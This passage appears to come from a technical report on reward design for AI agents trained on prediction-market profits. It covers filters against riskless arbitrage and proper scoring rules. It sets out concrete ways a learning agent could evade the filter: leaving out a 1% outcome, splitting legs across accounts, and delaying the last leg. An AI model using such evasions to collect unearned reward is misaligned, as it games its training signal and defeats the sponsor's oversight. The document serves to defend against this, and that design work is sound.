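An agent can avoid the filter by leaving out an unlikely outcome. In a race with five candidates, suppose a complete set of shares costs 95 cents and the weakest candidate's share costs 1 cent. The agent buys the other four for 94 cents. This position might pay nothing, so its riskless part is zero and the filter deducts nothing. If the weakest candidate has a 1% chance of winning, the agent makes 5 cents on average.

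**Use several accounts.** One account buys the home win and another buys the draw and the away win. Neither account holds a complete set.

The next table compares how quickly a learner would notice each gain. The last column gives the number of independent trades needed for the average profit to be two standard errors above zero.

| Strategy | Average profit per set or share | Standard deviation | Trades needed |
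|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast of 42% at a price of 40 cents | 2¢ | 49¢ | 2,400 |
| Delay the last leg | 5¢ | 2¢ | 1 |
| Leave out a 1% outcome | 5¢ | 10¢ | 16 |
| Two accounts, combined reward | 5¢ | 0 | 1 |
| Two accounts, separate rewards | 2.2¢ and 2.8¢ | 50¢ | 2,100 and 1,200 |

The last two rows differ because each account, taken alone, holds an ordinary bet. If training rewards each account separately and counts losses in full, splitting the legs between accounts makes the riskless gain almost as hard to learn from as a forecast. If training rewards the total but filters each account separately, the gain is easy to learn from. So the sponsor should apply the filter to whatever it rewards, either each account or the total.

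Revaluing the earlier legs, as with hedges across platforms, handles most delays between legs. It misses the gain if the prices of the first two legs have already risen enough to close the gap, but an agent that can tell which leg will rise is at least predicting prices.

The filter can treat a position with one missing candidate as a complete set from which the agent has sold that candidate's share. It deducts the 5 cents that the complete set would have earned. This leaves a 99% chance of gaining 1 cent and a 1% chance of losing 99 cents, which averages to zero. The filter needs a real offer price for the missing share, because a guess that is too low would remove honest profit.

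Testing the filter against scripted evaders before training takes fewer resources than repairing it as new evasions appear, since each round of training would search for whatever the latest version misses. Arora and Malpani's format suits this testing because the same recording and agent always produce the same result. The designer can therefore change one rule at a time and see which evasions get through.

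### Zero reward, deduction or penalty

When the filter catches an arbitrage, it can give the trade zero reward, deduct the riskless profit, or impose a further penalty. The first two have the same effect if the account holds only a complete set bought for 95 cents, but not if it also holds a position based on a forecast.

Suppose a rule gives zero reward to any market in which it finds arbitrage. An agent buys 200 Yes shares at 40 cents, and bad news sends the price to 10 cents, a loss of $60. If the agent then buys a single complete set for 99 cents, the rule detects the arbitrage and excludes the market, including the $60 loss. Sun and colleagues' first formula has the same weakness, because something the agent controls reduces its losses. Deducting the arbitrage profit instead would remove only the one cent earned on the set, and the loss would still count.

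Neither zero reward nor a deduction makes arbitrage unattractive if the filter sometimes misses it. With a 5-cent gain and a filter that catches 90% of cases, each attempt still earns half a cent on average. A penalty of k cents removes the incentive if

k > 5 × (1 − c)/c,

where c is the share of cases the filter catches. That's about 0.6 cents when c is 90%, 5 cents when it is 50%, and 45 cents when it is 10%.

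Weak filters need the largest penalties, but they often also produce the most false positives. If a filter wrongly flags one in ten honest closing trades, a 45-cent penalty costs an honest forecaster an average of 4.5 cents per closing trade, more than twice the 2-cent edge in the table. A penalty also widens the reward gap between detected and undetected arbitrage, so training may move faster towards forms of arbitrage that the filter misses.

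In *KellyBench*, Grady and colleagues suggest an optional penalty of another kind: a language model could judge agents during training and penalise those that abandon rule-based betting strategies. A judge might recognise an evasion that no fixed rule describes, but it can also make mistakes that agents can learn to exploit. Deducting the measured riskless profit is the safer default. Penalties make sense only where false positives are very rare, such as for trades between two accounts that the sponsor created.

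### Filtered profit or a proper score

A sponsor that wants only forecasts can avoid trading altogether and reward stated probabilities, which already works as a training method. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to train a model on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions, with web searches restricted to pages published before each question's cutoff. Calibration improved by 30% to 40%, and searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The model scored 0.254 on a version of the Brier score, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256, but a gap that small on 265 questions means little.

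A proper score can also include the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* shows that a bettor who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth should divide the whole budget according to their own probabilities, whatever the price. Someone who believes 60% puts 60 cents of each dollar on Yes and 40 cents on No. If the Yes price is q and the stated probability is p, each dollar becomes p/q if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't. The reward, the logarithm of that amount, is

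ln p − ln q, or ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q).

The reward is the forecaster's logarithmic score minus the market's. The forecaster can't change the market's score, so it still does best, on average, by reporting the probabilities it believes, and copying the price earns zero. If three football results are priced at 95 cents in total, the arbitrage adds ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051, whatever the forecast, so the sponsor can subtract it exactly without examining any trades. The sponsor must also fix the time of each forecast, because otherwise the model can wait for an outdated price.

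Scoring probabilities has drawbacks. The sponsor has to choose the questions, so the model gets no reward for finding a neglected market where the price is wrong. It also learns nothing about how much to stake or when to sell. Small edges take longer to detect, too. If the price is 40 cents and the correct forecast is 42%, it takes about 9,700 questions for the difference in Brier scores to reach two standard errors above zero, compared with about 2,400 for the profit on one share. But the profit shows only which side is better to buy.

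Better forecasts don't always bring better trading results. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets for one of their models, and the bets made $54 on $428. But in *The losing winner*, a 2025 experiment by Jang, Kim and Zhang cited by Wang and colleagues, training on the share of correct predictions improved accuracy and worsened trading returns. The most accurate agent lost 14.8%. The reward ignored confidence, so it wasn't a proper score. The result is therefore stronger evidence against counting correct answers than against scoring probabilities.

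A sponsor that wants both a forecaster and a trader can train them separately. The forecaster receives the proper score. The trading code then works from saved forecasts, as in Raven's replay, and the sponsor filters the code's profit. If the code learns to evade the filter, it can still waste money or distort its own results, but it can't change the forecaster's probabilities.
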